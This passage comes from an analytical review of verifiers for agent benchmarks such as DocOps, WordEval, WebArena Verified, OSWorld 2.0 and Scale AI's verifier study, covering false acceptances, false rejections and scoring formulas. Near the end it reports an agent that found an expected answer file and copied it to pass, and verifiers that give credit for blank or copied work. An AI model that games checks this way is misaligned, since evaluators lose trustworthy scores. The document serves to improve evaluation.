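Preservation conditions cover only the properties listed in them. In one case from *DocOps*, the agent put the slides in the right order but also changed their dimensions, and the verifier passed the result because no condition covered slide size. A broader condition would have caught the change, but it could also reject a change that the task required. Wu and Wu describe a checker that flagged a new row about cancelled flights as an unrequested change, although the instruction asked the agent to list those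 flights separately.

Keyword checks are a weak test of meaning. In another OfficeEditBench task, WorkBuddy changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but dropped the requirement for a compliant invoice. A check that only searched for "30 days" would pass the new clause. Wu and Wu's checker caught the omission by comparing the clause with a fuller expected text.

A check in the same benchmark rejected Codex's presentation notes because they lacked a specific Chinese phrase meaning "already excluded". The rejection is doubtful, since the notes gave the expected figures and stated that these excluded four cancelled flights. A longer list of accepted phrases would help, but a program that only searches for phrases cannot check whether the sentence around them is true.

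### How often the verdicts were right

To test the *DocOps* verifiers, a doctoral student in computer science inspected 128 of the agents' results and judged whether each should pass. The student's judgments matched the verifiers' on 122 (95.3%). The verifiers passed three results that the student failed and failed three that the student passed.

The paper does not give the number of correct results in the sample, which is needed to calculate the two error rates. But the team later selected 36 results that both the student and the verifier had passed. With the three that the verifier wrongly rejected, the sample had at least 39 correct results, so the false-rejection rate was at most three in 39, or 7.7%. At most 89 results were wrong, so the false-acceptance rate was at least three in 89, or 3.4%. It could be much higher if only a few results were wrong.

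*DocOps* also tested its verifiers by damaging each of the 36 correct files in five ways. The verifiers caught 174 of the 180 faults (96.7%), but 72 of those faults were deleted or unreadable files, which almost any verifier would reject. The verifiers caught 102 of the other 108 (94.4%) and did worst on damaged structure, missing three of 36. *DocOps* argues that one of the missed faults was harmless because it changed only a worksheet-view setting unrelated to the task.

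*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of both error rates for Word documents. The benchmark has 642 editing tasks, and its checker opens each file in Microsoft Word and reads the properties that Word calculates. This should avoid most errors over inherited formatting. The checker compares the relevant properties with those of a reference document and tests whether specified content is unchanged. A list numbered by typing "1." and "2." fails because Word does not treat it as a list and will not renumber it.

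Three people judged 303 of the agents' documents without seeing the checker's verdicts. They were instructed to accept any valid way of carrying out the request. Park and colleagues left out 41 damaged files and four on which the judges reached no majority. By majority vote, the judges passed 167 of the remaining 258 and failed 91. The table compares these verdicts with those of several automatic methods.

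| Method | Wrong documents accepted | Correct documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Properties read through Word | 5 of 91 (5.5%) | 28 of 167 (16.8%) |
| Word's own document comparison | 2 of 91 (2.2%) | 100 of 167 (59.9%) |
| Page images at least 0.99 similar | 41 of 91 (45.1%) | 27 of 167 (16.2%) |
| Page images at least 0.999 similar | 7 of 91 (7.7%) | 46 of 167 (27.5%) |
| Model judge (GPT-6 Astra) | 11 of 91 (12.1%) | 20 of 167 (12.0%) |

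Testing selected properties worked much better than comparing whole documents with a reference. Word's comparison reported every edited SmartArt diagram as one deletion and one insertion, so it rejected all 13 that were correct. The model judge rejected fewer correct documents than the property checks, but accepted more than twice as many wrong ones.

The property checker passed all 303 reference documents, so that test did not reveal that the checker would reject one in six correct documents from agents. The error rate may also differ between agents, since Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5 scored 87.1%, and the maximum would be about 83% if the checker rejected 16.8% of every agent's correct documents. The checker failed 59 of the 618 documents that Opus 5 delivered (9.5%), and some of those failures are doubtful. When Opus 5 wrote the equations for sin *x* and ln *x*, it added an invisible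 character that marks a function, and the checker failed the documents although the equations looked the same.

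## Extracted fields: from matching text to comparing typed values

Some agents return only a value rather than a document, such as the number of orders in March or the date an invoice is due. The same value can be written in many ways. For example, "£1,240.50" and "GBP 1240.5" are the same amount, so whoever writes the verifier has to decide whether to compare the text or the amounts.

WebArena's checker originally compared the characters in extracted fields and later compared the amounts they represent. The benchmark has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites: an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, the code-hosting site GitLab, a map and Wikipedia.

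### Strings, addresses and page elements

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses separate checks for answers to questions and for changes to a website. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark that reuses these checks, defines them as follows.

- The string check compares the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways. An exact match requires identical text. An inclusion match accepts any answer that contains the reference. A fuzzy match asks a language model whether the two mean the same thing.
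- The URL check compares the address of the last page the agent opened with the expected address.
- The program check reads particular elements of a web page after the agent has finished and compares them with expected values.

Suppose the reference answer is "Quest Lumaflex™ Band", a product in WebArena's shop. An agent that replies "The best seller is Quest Lumaflex™ Band" fails an exact match but passes an inclusion match. An agent that leaves out the trademark sign fails both. An agent that lists every product in the shop passes the inclusion match without answering the question.

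*Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a web agent, counts 176 tasks checked by inclusion match and 45 by exact match. It replaces both checks with a majority vote of five model judges, partly to catch wrong answers that happen to contain the reference answer.

The other two checks depend on details of the site that the user may not care about. Two addresses can show the same page, and a program check stops working if a redesign moves the element it reads.

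### Correct runs that the checker rejected

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often the original checks reject good work. They ran GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without written directions for the site. The agent kept structured notes on its progress in all four settings.

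Reviewers then examined every recorded failure against the state of the website, the screenshots and the final answer. They overturned a failure if the answer was right but had a different format, harmless extra words or a different order that the task did not forbid. They also overturned it if the agent had made the requested change but the final text rule missed it. They did not accept half-completed forms, or a claim of success that appeared only in the agent's notes.

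| Directions | Actions allowed | Recorded successes | Successes after review | Share of correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 15 | 49 | 58 | 15.5% |
| Yes | 15 | 49 | 61 | 19.7% |
| No | 25 | 43 | 57 | 24.6% |
| Yes | 25 | 51 | 63 | 19.0% |

In total, the checker rejected 47 of 239 correct runs, or about one in five. This rate counts every recorded success as correct, because the reviewers examined only failures. The 47 runs were 10% of all recorded failures, compared with 21.7% in Dong and colleagues' much smaller WebArena sample.

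These errors were large enough to change a developer's conclusions. Without directions, the recorded score fell by six tasks when the agent was allowed 25 actions instead of 15, but the reviewed score fell by only one. With 15 actions, the directions seemed to make no difference to the recorded score, but the reviewed scores with and without them differed by three tasks. Gan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so differences this small could also be due to chance.

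Some cases are hard to classify. In one task, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It found the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, by its fourth step, but then submitted its final action in an invalid format. A program that required a valid reply would not have received the answer, even though a person watching the screen would have seen it.

### Comparing values by type

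*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) audited all 812 tasks and rebuilt the checks. The agent must now return its answer as JSON, a text format with named fields, and the verifier normalises each field by type before comparing it.

One task asks for the "monthly count of successful orders 01/2023-05/2023". ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, part of the documentation from the software company that publishes the repaired benchmark, shows how the verifier grades one agent's answer:

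1. The agent returns five records, each with a month and a count. It writes the months as "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May".
2. The verifier converts the months to full names in lower case, so "Jan" becomes "january". It converts the counts to numbers, so 12 becomes 12.0.
3. It compares the converted records with the expected ones. All five match, and the answer passes.

A plain text comparison with "January" would have failed this answer on its first word. The verifier similarly converts dates, currency, web addresses and coordinates.

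The type has to suit the field. A verifier that converted US postal codes to numbers would turn Boston's 02108 into 2108 and could no longer distinguish the complete code from a truncated one. Even with typed comparison, someone has to decide whether the trademark sign in the product name matters, because the name is still text.

The agent must also state what kind of task it performed (retrieving data, changing something or navigating to a page) and whether it succeeded. This catches a false acceptance in the original benchmark, which passed an agent that opened the right page but never retrieved the data the user wanted. The rule can also be too strict. If a user asks to see a page, and the agent opens it but reports a failed attempt to retrieve data, the verifier fails the task.

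El hattami and colleagues report that the repair reduced false negatives by about 11% for the agent they tested. The size of the improvement depends on what the 11% is a percentage of. If it is a relative cut and the old checks had rejected, for example, 50 correct results, the repaired checks would still reject 44 or 45 of them. If it means 11 percentage points of all tasks, the repair corrected about 89 verdicts, and the gain is somewhat larger than the 5.5 to 8.5 points that Gan and colleagues recovered by hand.

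### Questions rewritten to suit the checker

Typed comparison works only if the agent knows which fields to return. One task originally asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by car. Agents gave anything from a short address to a long one with the town and county. According to ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, a description of the changes to the data, the repaired task asks for each airport's name, state and postal code. These fields are easy to compare, but the task no longer tests whether the agent can find the street.

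ServiceNow also removed the language model that judged fuzzy matches, because its verdicts could vary between runs. This meant rewriting open questions so that a program could grade them exactly. In an example from ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, "What are the main criticisms of this product?" became a request for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. An agent can answer the new question by filtering on the star rating, without understanding the criticisms, so the score is more reliable but measures a narrower skill.

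The new checks on navigation and on changes to a website read a log of the browser's network traffic. If a task is to publish a forum post, the verifier searches the log for the request a browser sends when a user submits the form. Redesigning the page does not affect this check, and evaluators can regrade a stored run without starting the websites.

But the check tests how the agent did the work as well as the result. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, an agent that writes a program and calls the website's functions directly. Baya can publish the correct post without sending the browser request, and the repaired verifier would then reject it. Its developers went back to checking the resulting page. For navigation tasks, they required the agent to return information found only on the destination page.

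Relying on a traffic log could also cause a false acceptance. If an agent published the post and then deleted it by mistake, the log would still contain the successful request, so a verifier that looked only for that request would pass the run. Reading the forum at the end of the run would show that the post was gone.

### Precision and recall for fields in a document

In document extraction benchmarks, the verifier can also compare either characters or values, but it has many more fields to check. The agent receives a PDF, such as an invoice, and fills in a record with the supplier, the date, the total and one row for each item. The verifier then compares the agent's record with a golden record.

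With exact matching, each field is either right or wrong. Precision is the share of returned values that are correct, and recall is the share of values in the golden record that the agent found. If the golden record has ten values and the agent returns eight, of which seven are correct, precision is 7/8, or 87.5%, and recall is 7/10, or 70%. F1, the usual combined score, is twice the number of correct values divided by the number of returned and golden values combined, which here is 14/18, or 77.8%.

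A wrong value reduces both precision and recall, while an empty field reduces only recall. Penalizing wrong values more seems reasonable for invoices, since a clerk can see that a total is missing but may pay a wrong one.

The score also depends on how results are averaged. Suppose an agent gets all 98 fields right in a long invoice and both fields wrong in a short receipt. Pooling the fields gives 98%, while averaging the two documents' scores gives 50%. Pooling is more useful for knowing how many fields need correcting, and averaging by document is more useful for knowing how many documents do.

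### Similarity by edit distance

Exact matching marks a field wrong for even a small reading error. If a scan is blurred and the agent reads "Harlow Stationers" as "Harlow Stationars", the record is still useful. Many document benchmarks therefore use average normalised Levenshtein similarity, or ANLS, which researchers introduced in 2019 for questions about text in photographs.

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Let *o* be the agent's answer and *a* an accepted answer. Then

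NL(*a*, *o*) = distance between *a* and *o* / length of the longer text

*s*(*a*, *o*) = 1 − NL(*a*, *o*) if NL(*a*, *o*) < 0.5, otherwise 0.

If *N* is the number of questions and *a*ᵢⱼ is the *j*th accepted answer to question *i*, the score for the whole benchmark is

ANLS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *s*(*a*ᵢⱼ, *o*ᵢ).

The threshold of 0.5 prevents answers from earning credit for sharing only a few letters with the reference by chance. Taking the maximum means that the agent's answer is scored against the closest accepted answer.

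This works well for names but badly for amounts and dates. Suppose an invoice total is 1,240.50 and the agent returns 1,249.50. One of the eight characters differs, so NL is 1/8 and the score is 0.875, even though the amount is wrong by £9.

Suppose the due date is 31/12/2025 and the agent returns 2025-12-31. Each text has ten characters. The shortest way to turn one into the other is to replace nine of them, because only the seventh, a 2, is the same in both. NL is 0.9, which is above the threshold, so the correct date scores 0.

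Edit distance also does not depend on where in a number the error occurs. An answer of 9,240,500.00 for 1,240,500.00 scores 0.917, although it is wrong by eight million. A single wrong digit lowers the score more in a short number. An answer of 17 for 12 scores 0 because half of its characters are wrong.

These scores can rank a worse agent above a better one. An agent that gets one digit wrong in every eight-character amount averages 0.875 but never produces a usable one. An agent that gets 80% of the amounts right and leaves the rest blank averages 0.8. A user would prefer the second agent, and exact matching would rank it higher, with a score of 0.8 against 0 for the first.

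Converting both dates to 2025-12-31 before comparing them fixes the date example. The wrong amount still needs a numeric comparison. ANLS*, a 2024 metric, extends the measure to lists and nested records but still compares the values inside them by edit distance.

### Choosing a comparison for each field

Benchmark designers can instead choose a comparison rule for each field. ExtractBench, a 2026 benchmark of extraction from PDFs, puts the rule in the schema, the formal description of the fields an agent must fill. Identifiers can then be matched exactly, quantities within a tolerance, and names by meaning. TimeWarp (2026), a benchmark for web agents, similarly has separate functions for checking text, numbers, ordered lists and unordered lists. An answer must pass every function its task uses.

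The table lists errors that some simple rules would cause. The date in the third example comes from a British invoice, where 03/04/2026 means 3 April.

| Field | Rule | Wrong value that passes | Right value that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of £48,310.00 | Accept anything within 1% | £48,000.00 | – |
| Interest rate of 0.040 | Accept anything within 0.01 | 0.045 | – |
| Date printed as 03/04/2026 | Read the month first | 2026-03-04 | 3 April 2026 |
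| Total of £1,240.50 | Ignore currency symbols | $1,240.50 | – |
| Total of £1,240.50 | Compare the text | – | GBP 1,240.50 |
| Order number that the invoice lacks | Score only fields that have a value in the golden record | An invented number | – |
| Order number that the invoice lacks | Require the field with an explicit empty value | – | A record that omits the field |

**Numeric tolerance.** An absolute tolerance allows the same difference for every number, and a relative tolerance allows a percentage of the expected value. Relative tolerance suits measurements and figures read from a chart, where larger values usually have larger reading errors. It fails when the expected value is zero, because any percentage of zero is zero, so even a result of 0.0000001 is rejected.

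A checker needs no tolerance for misread invoice amounts, because the invoice prints the correct total to the penny. It may need a tiny tolerance for arithmetic, because most programming languages store decimals in binary, so adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. Converting amounts to whole pence before the comparison avoids this rounding error without accepting any wrong total.

**Units and currency.** A balance sheet may have "£'000" at the top of a column and 48,310 in a cell, which means £48.31 million. If the golden record has 48,310 and the agent returns 48,310,000, both may be right. A tolerance wide enough to accept both would accept almost anything, so the schema has to specify the unit. A separate currency field also helps, because "$" could mean US or Canadian dollars. Separators are ambiguous too, since "1.240" means 1.24 in Britain and 1,240 in Germany.

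**Ambiguous dates.** Some date-reading software assumes that the month comes first unless the first number is above 12. On the same British invoice, it would read 31/12/2025 correctly but misread 03/04/2026 as 4 March. A test whose only date falls after the 12th of the month would not expose the fault. The benchmark's author can avoid it by storing golden dates in an unambiguous form and telling the agent to use the same form. The agent then has to work out the invoice's date convention, which is already part of its job.

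**Empty and absent fields.** A field in a golden record may be empty because the document has no such value, in which case the checker should accept an empty answer and penalise an invented one. It may also be empty because the value is illegible, which might justify either an empty answer or a good guess, or because the annotator missed the value, which makes the label wrong. Zero is different from empty, because an invoice with a printed discount of £0.00 contains a discount field and an invoice without a discount line does not.

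Credit for correctly empty fields can also inflate scores. If a schema covers many kinds of invoice and 60% of its fields are empty in a typical record, an agent that returns nothing scores 60% on field accuracy. A no-op test would reveal this. The same agent scores zero on recall over the fields that have values.

### Pairing repeated rows

An invoice usually has several item rows, so the verifier must decide which of the agent's rows to compare with which golden row. Suppose the golden record lists paper at £45.00, toner at £90.00 and envelopes at £12.50, and the agent leaves out the paper row.

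If the verifier pairs rows by position, it compares the agent's toner with the golden paper and the agent's envelopes with the golden toner. It finds no correct rows, although two of the three are fully correct.

Pairing rows by a key, such as the product code, solves that problem but works only if the agent reads the key correctly. If the agent reads code T-118 as T-113, the verifier finds one missing row and one extra row. The agent then loses credit for every field in the row, including the quantity and price it read correctly. Keys also fail when an invoice lists the same product twice.

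A third method, which ANLS* uses for unordered lists, looks for the pairing with the highest total similarity. In the example, it pairs toner with toner and envelopes with envelopes, and counts the paper as missing. It tolerates both a changed order and a misread code.

Ignoring order is wrong when the order is part of the answer. If the user asks for the three best-selling products in order, a verifier that ignores order will accept a wrong ranking. Gan and colleagues overturned failures based on ordering only where the task had not requested an order, and the verifier should apply the same condition.

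A verifier that compares rows as sets to ignore their order can miss a dropped duplicate, because a set keeps only one copy of each item. If the supplier charged for two identical deliveries and the agent recorded one, the two sets match and the verifier passes an incomplete record.

### Right values in the wrong record

An agent can read every value correctly and still put some in the wrong place. Suppose it processes two invoices, one from Harlow for £1,240.50 and one from Mercer for £980.00, and swaps the amounts. The company would underpay Harlow by £260.50 and overpay Mercer by the same sum.

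Suppose an agent extracts two payment records, each with a name and an amount, but swaps the amounts. A checker that pools the values from both records finds both names and both amounts, so it reports 100% precision and recall. A checker that compares the fields within each record finds two of four correct and reports 50%. If a record counts only when all its fields are correct, the score is zero. This last score best reflects how useful the work is, since neither record is fit for a payment.

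The error can occur in WebArena too. If the verifier for the monthly orders had searched the answer for the five months and five counts separately, it would have accepted an answer that swapped the January and February counts. Keeping each month and its count in one record prevents this. KIEval, a 2025 metric for document extraction, scores groups of related values as well as single values, so a correct price paired with the wrong product does not earn full credit.

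### Errors in the reference answers

Typed comparison cannot correct a wrong reference answer. Some of WebArena's reference answers were wrong, as was the golden file in OSWorld's "medium price" task. The *Surfer 2* developers reviewed WebArena's data by hand and corrected 71 tasks, about 9% of the total. In one task, the expected answer was 24 orders, but the correct number was 21.

Some of the 71 corrections concerned answers, while others fixed spelling in the instructions, such as changing "canlled" to "cancelled", or replaced parts of an expected web address. The agent scored 69.6% with the corrections and 67.4% without them, a difference of about 18 tasks.

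Errors also remained after the larger repair. Baya's developers used the revised instructions and reference answers from WebArena Verified for 623 single-website tasks. They excluded 42 of the tasks (6.7%) as ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably, and corrected further reference answers where they found mistakes. Another team might exclude fewer, since whether an instruction is too vague is partly a matter of judgement.

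Evaluators can check invoice labels with simple arithmetic, which they can't do for most web questions. The item amounts should add up to the subtotal, and the subtotal plus tax should equal the total. If a golden record fails this check, it contains a labelling or supplier mistake, and a person should look at the document. The check misses errors that leave the sums correct, such as a due date copied into the invoice-date field. To find those, evaluators can look for fields where several agents give the same answer but the golden record differs.

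After correcting a label, evaluators need to know which old scores the correction affects. The result files described in ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results* show the agent's original value, the converted value and the expected value side by side, so a reader can tell whether a failure came from the agent or the conversion. They also contain checksums, short codes that change whenever the verifier's code or the task data changes. Because the agent's answer and the traffic log are saved, evaluators can grade the same run under the old and new versions and see how much of an increase in score comes from the fix.

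## Scale AI: corrupting the most important number in 38 documents

A corruption test can find false acceptances, which reviews of failed runs cannot. *Who Grades the Graders?*, which Scale AI published in September 2026, reports a test in which the company changed the most important number in finished office documents. None of its verifiers rejected the damaged versions.

### The experiment

Shi and colleagues used coding models to write 603 verifiers, each of which gave its reference answer a full score of 1.0. They then took 38 tasks from areas such as finance, law and engineering and changed the most important number in each deliverable, which would make the document worthless to a client.

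Twenty-five of the 38 verifiers still returned 1.0. In the other 13, the item that tested the number failed, but this lowered the total score by only 0.4–10.7%.

The source is a company's blog post about its own training data, and it omits much of the information needed to generalise from the result. Shi and colleagues do not name the coding models, give the item weights or explain how they chose the 38 tasks and how the 603 verifiers relate to them. If each verifier grades one task, the test covered about 6% of the verifiers.

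They also don't give the score a deliverable needs to pass, and the finding that no document failed depends on that score. The largest drop left a score of about 0.89, so a pass mark of 0.9 would have failed at least one document. If a pass had required every item to succeed, the verifiers would have failed 13 of the 38. The 25 perfect scores are stronger evidence because those documents would have passed at any pass mark.

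Scale AI sells training data, and in the same post it recommends its own method for building verifiers. It therefore benefits if readers distrust simpler methods, although the verifiers that failed the test were its own.

The *DocOps* verifiers did much better in their own corruption test, partly because one failed condition fails the whole task. That rule does not explain the 25 verifiers that detected nothing. The kind of damage probably matters too, since changing one number leaves a document's headings, tables and wording intact.

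### Checks that never read the number

Suppose an agent writes a memo advising a client to buy a company for £12.4 million. The verifier checks that the memo has the required sections, a table of ten similar companies, a list of sources and the right fonts. If someone changes the price to £21.4 million, the memo still passes every check, because none of them covers the price.

The reference answer cannot expose this omission. It contains the correct price, and it scores 1.0 whether or not any check looks at it.

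Even a verifier that checks the price can miss the change if it finds the correct figure elsewhere in the memo. Shi and colleagues do not break down the 25 misses by cause.

*Veritas* (2026) reports the same fault in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. One of that benchmark's official verifiers compares five totals but does not check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks to work that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

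Scale AI's remedy is that before a new verifier is used, someone runs it on a defective artifact and confirms that the score falls. For the memo, the verifier's author would add a check on the recommended price and rerun the verifier on the £21.4 million version. This method tests only for errors that someone thought to introduce, so a verifier that catches a wrong price may still pass a memo that names the wrong company.

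### How an average hides a failed check

The 13 verifiers that detected the error combined their items by a weighted average. If item *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and *x*ᵢ is 1 when the item passes and 0 when it fails, then

score = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ.

Suppose the memo's items have a total weight of 50 and the new check on the price has a weight of 2. If only that check fails, the score is 48/50, or 0.96. The smallest drop in the experiment, 0.4%, corresponds to failing a check with a weight of 1 out of a total of 250.

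Dilution gets worse as a verifier becomes more thorough, because each new check on a font or a heading increases the total weight and the price counts for less.

A hard gate on the price prevents this. The verifier multiplies the average by 1 if the price is right and by 0 if it is wrong. The table compares the two rules with a third that requires every item to pass. The formatting items have a combined weight of 10.

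| Memo | Weighted average | Every item must pass | Hard gate on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong price, everything else correct | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct price, all formatting items wrong | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Everything correct, but the price check does not recognise "£12.4m" | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted average ranks the memo with the wrong price above the one with bad formatting, although the client could safely use only the badly formatted one. The hard gate ranks them correctly and still gives the badly formatted memo partial credit.

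The hard gate makes a checker's mistakes more damaging. In the last row, mistakenly rejecting the price takes 1.00 off a correct memo's score, compared with 0.04 under the weighted average. The audit by Dong and colleagues found that such mistakes do happen. An author who turns a check into a gate should therefore first test it on valid variants, such as "£12.4m", "£12,400,000" and "12.4 million pounds", as well as on wrong prices.

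A gate would have helped with only 13 of the 38 documents, because the other 25 verifiers had no working check on the number to turn into a gate. Shi and colleagues do not report repeating the experiment with gates in place.

Gates can also remove the learning signal in training. If a model gets the price wrong in every attempt at a task, every attempt scores zero, and a nearly finished memo scores the same as a blank page. Shi and colleagues recommend gates for core facts and graded scores for the learning signal, but do not specify how to combine the two into one reward. A trainer could cap the score at, say, 0.5 when the price is wrong. Improving the rest of the memo would then still raise the score, but a high score would require the right price.

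### OSWorld 2.0's weighted checkpoints

Shi and colleagues also criticise two tasks in OSWorld 2.0. In Task 010, the checklist task, which is graded by a single comparison, a leading model scored below two weaker ones. The leading model may have made a real mistake, so the ranking does not prove that the grader was wrong. But a zero does not show how much of the work the model had done.

In task 018, the agent has to arrange a meeting using email and a calendar. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent that schedules the meeting with a small difference in formatting or timing gets zero, the same as an agent that never tried. They do not say how large the difference is. A five-minute shift might not matter, but a shift that makes the meeting overlap with another appointment is a real error.

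These criticisms fit poorly with the published design. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks with an average of 27.25 checkpoints each, and presents partial credit as an improvement on the first version's pass-or-fail scoring. A few tasks could still depend on a single comparison despite that average, and the paper mentions that task 010 requires an exact final state or format. Shi and colleagues may well be right about both tasks, but two tasks of 108 do not show that all-or-nothing grading is typical of the benchmark.

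XLANG Lab did look for such faults. A coding agent wrote tests for each task's scoring, two people completed the task independently, and several leading agents then attempted it. The reviewers looked for checks that would accept wrong answers, such as a checker for the shortest walking route that tested only the points along the way and would have accepted a driving route. They also looked for checks that penalised harmless formatting differences. When they found one, they loosened the check, clarified the instruction or removed the task. If Shi and colleagues describe task 018 correctly, XLANG Lab's reviewers missed its fault.

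Other tasks may have similar problems. The developers used GPT-5.5 to label the causes of failure, and people checked the labels. In this analysis, 46 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 108 runs and 33 runs by MiniMax M3 plausibly involved a mismatch between the intended or visible result and the state that the scoring program recorded. The label also covers expired sessions and missing files, so these figures are not rates of false rejection.

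XLANG Lab does not appear to have replied to Scale AI's post, and it is unclear whether it has changed the two tasks. The lab makes corrections only in new, dated releases. Steel, a company that keeps its own leaderboard for the benchmark, notes that the June and August 2026 releases differ in tasks and grading. Both predate the post, and Shi and colleagues do not say which one they examined.

OSWorld 2.0 is also open to the opposite problem, dilution. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark's binary score counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes, while its partial score is the average share of checkpoints satisfied. On a task with 27 equally weighted checkpoints, one failure would leave a partial score of 96.3%.

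The checkpoints carry different weights, which should help. In a talk reported in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the benchmark's co-leader Mengqi Yuan said that entering a name correctly might earn a little credit, while handling the information the task depends on earns much more. But the program grades each checkpoint independently, so an agent that gets an early step wrong can still earn partial credit for later ones, even though missing any checkpoint means failing the task on the binary score.

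The two scores can rank the same model's runs differently. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists these results for Claude Opus 5 at three settings for how long it reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| Extra high | 33.33% | 73.11% |
| High | 36.89% | 68.92% |

Going from the high to the extra high setting raised the partial score by about four points and lowered the binary score by about four. Chance may explain some of this, since one task is worth about one point of the binary score. At the maximum setting, if every completed task earned full credit, the unfinished tasks averaged about 60% partial credit. That average could include both half-finished work and nearly perfect work with a wrong total, which the partial score alone does not distinguish.

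*OSWorld 2.0* treats the binary score as its main result, but companies often advertise the partial score, which Steel also uses to rank agents. A buyer who wants to know how often an agent finishes the job needs the binary score.

### Programs and model judges

Scale AI starts with criteria written by people, turns those that a program can test accurately into programmatic checks, and leaves the rest to a model judge. The post's evidence on the judge is mainly individual cases, but they illustrate two different faults.

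The first is inconsistency. Shi and colleagues gave their judge three byte-identical copies of an output, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. The program gave all three the same score. The judge's 0.175 range is larger than the largest penalty for a corrupted number in the 38-document test. If its scores for good documents vary as much, a single score could not reliably reveal a penalty of that size.

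Averaging several readings would reduce the variation at a higher cost, but it would not correct an error that the judge makes every time. One such error arose because the software that prepared documents for the judge extracted text and tables but left out chart images. When Shi and colleagues submitted the reference answer to a financial memo task, a document they knew to be perfect, the judge gave it only 0.5. After they added a vision model to process the charts, the same document scored 0.98.

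The missing images do not fully explain the low score. Shi and colleagues report that the judge marked the chart items as correct while stating that it could not verify the data. That would have given the memo undeserved credit, yet it lost half its marks, and they do not explain why. The undeserved credit is also worrying because the judge might have given it to a wrong chart. With the vision model in place, the judge detected a chart in which another model had drawn the bar for a loss as a gain, and that memo's score fell to 0.35.

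A program that reads only text will also miss a wrong bar in a chart image, but it will miss it every time, which makes the fault easier to reproduce.

Shi and colleagues also report that their programs agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed, so the programs seldom rejected what the judge accepted. But a program that passed everything would score 100% on this measure. The figure doesn't measure how often the programs accepted what the judge rejected, which is the kind of error that the corruption test exposed.

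OSWorld 2.0 tested its judges more systematically. It compared four judges with human labels on every model-graded checkpoint, using three intermediate states from each of 20 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human labels on 98.5% of checkpoints, and GPT-5.4 at medium effort on 93.0%. Judgements about text were generally more reliable than judgements about images. The agreement figures combine false acceptances and false rejections, so they do not show which was more common.

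These judges had an easier task than Scale AI's, which had to score whole documents. They answered yes-or-no questions about particular properties, such as whether an edited image meets a stated requirement. The benchmark also limits the effect of their errors, since model judges decide 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of the score on any task.

It would be sensible to have a program check the price, the table and the number of pages in the memo, and a judge assess whether the argument supports the recommendation. The judge should see the pages as a reader would, including the charts.

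### Credit for blank or copied work

Scale AI found that some verifiers reward agents for leaving files unchanged. In the worst cases, blank templates and unedited originals scored over 80%. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of 240 office tasks, reports a milder version of this fault. All 240 reference solutions received full marks, but an empty output folder still scored 0.10 to 0.25 on seven document tasks and 0.05 to 0.20 on 15 spreadsheet tasks.

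The document tasks gave this credit mainly for unchanged source files. An agent should leave source files alone, but an agent that does nothing also meets this requirement. The author could instead fail any agent that changes a source file and give no credit for leaving the files unchanged.

Loose number matching can be even more lenient, giving a score of 1.0 to a block of unlabelled figures. Some of the text checks that Shi and colleagues examined also gave agents credit for copying the instruction into the document.

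A verifier can reward copying even if it requires every value in its proper place. In one of Scale AI's tasks, the agent had to clean a dataset and produce a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck. Most of the score came from matching a set of expected files, so an agent could score well by reproducing the expected values without cleaning the data. The verifier also tested the same figures in all three files, so one correct figure earned credit three times.

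Shi and colleagues changed the verifier to recompute the results from the agent's own submission. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 orders of £100 each, including 40 duplicates, so the correct total is £96,000. An agent that writes £96,000 in the report but leaves the duplicates in the spreadsheet would pass a check that only compares the reported total with the correct one. If the verifier adds up the agent's spreadsheet, it gets £100,000, which does not match the report, so the work fails.

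Recomputing cannot replace the reference entirely. If an agent wrongly deletes 100 orders and reports the resulting total of £90,000, its spreadsheet and report agree, and only a comparison with the expected total or the original data will expose the error. Shi and colleagues therefore keep the reference as a secondary check. They also merge repeated criteria so that one figure can't earn credit three times, but an error in that figure then loses the agent fewer points. An essential figure therefore needs a larger weight or a gate.

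Neither method catches an agent that copies a correct answer in full. On another task, an agent asked to prepare two financial risk reports found the expected answer file, extracted its text and copied it word for word. The reports passed, and recomputing their figures would presumably have confirmed them. Shi and colleagues look for this kind of cheating in the record of the agent's actions. Benchmark authors can prevent it more simply by keeping the answer file off the agent's machine.

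## Veritas: running known right and wrong answers through official verifiers

*Veritas*, which researchers at ByteDance and two American universities published in November 2026, tests the verifiers of benchmarks that other teams had released, using both correct and wrong artifacts. Scale AI, by contrast, tested only its own verifiers and damaged each of its 38 documents in one way.

The paper mainly presents a system that writes verifiers. The researchers tested the system by comparing its verdicts with the official ones, so they first had to check which official verdicts were reliable. Their audit confirmed faults in six benchmarks, of which Agents' Last Exam, τ²-bench and MCP-Atlas are the closest to office work.

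### Test runs made from a reference solution

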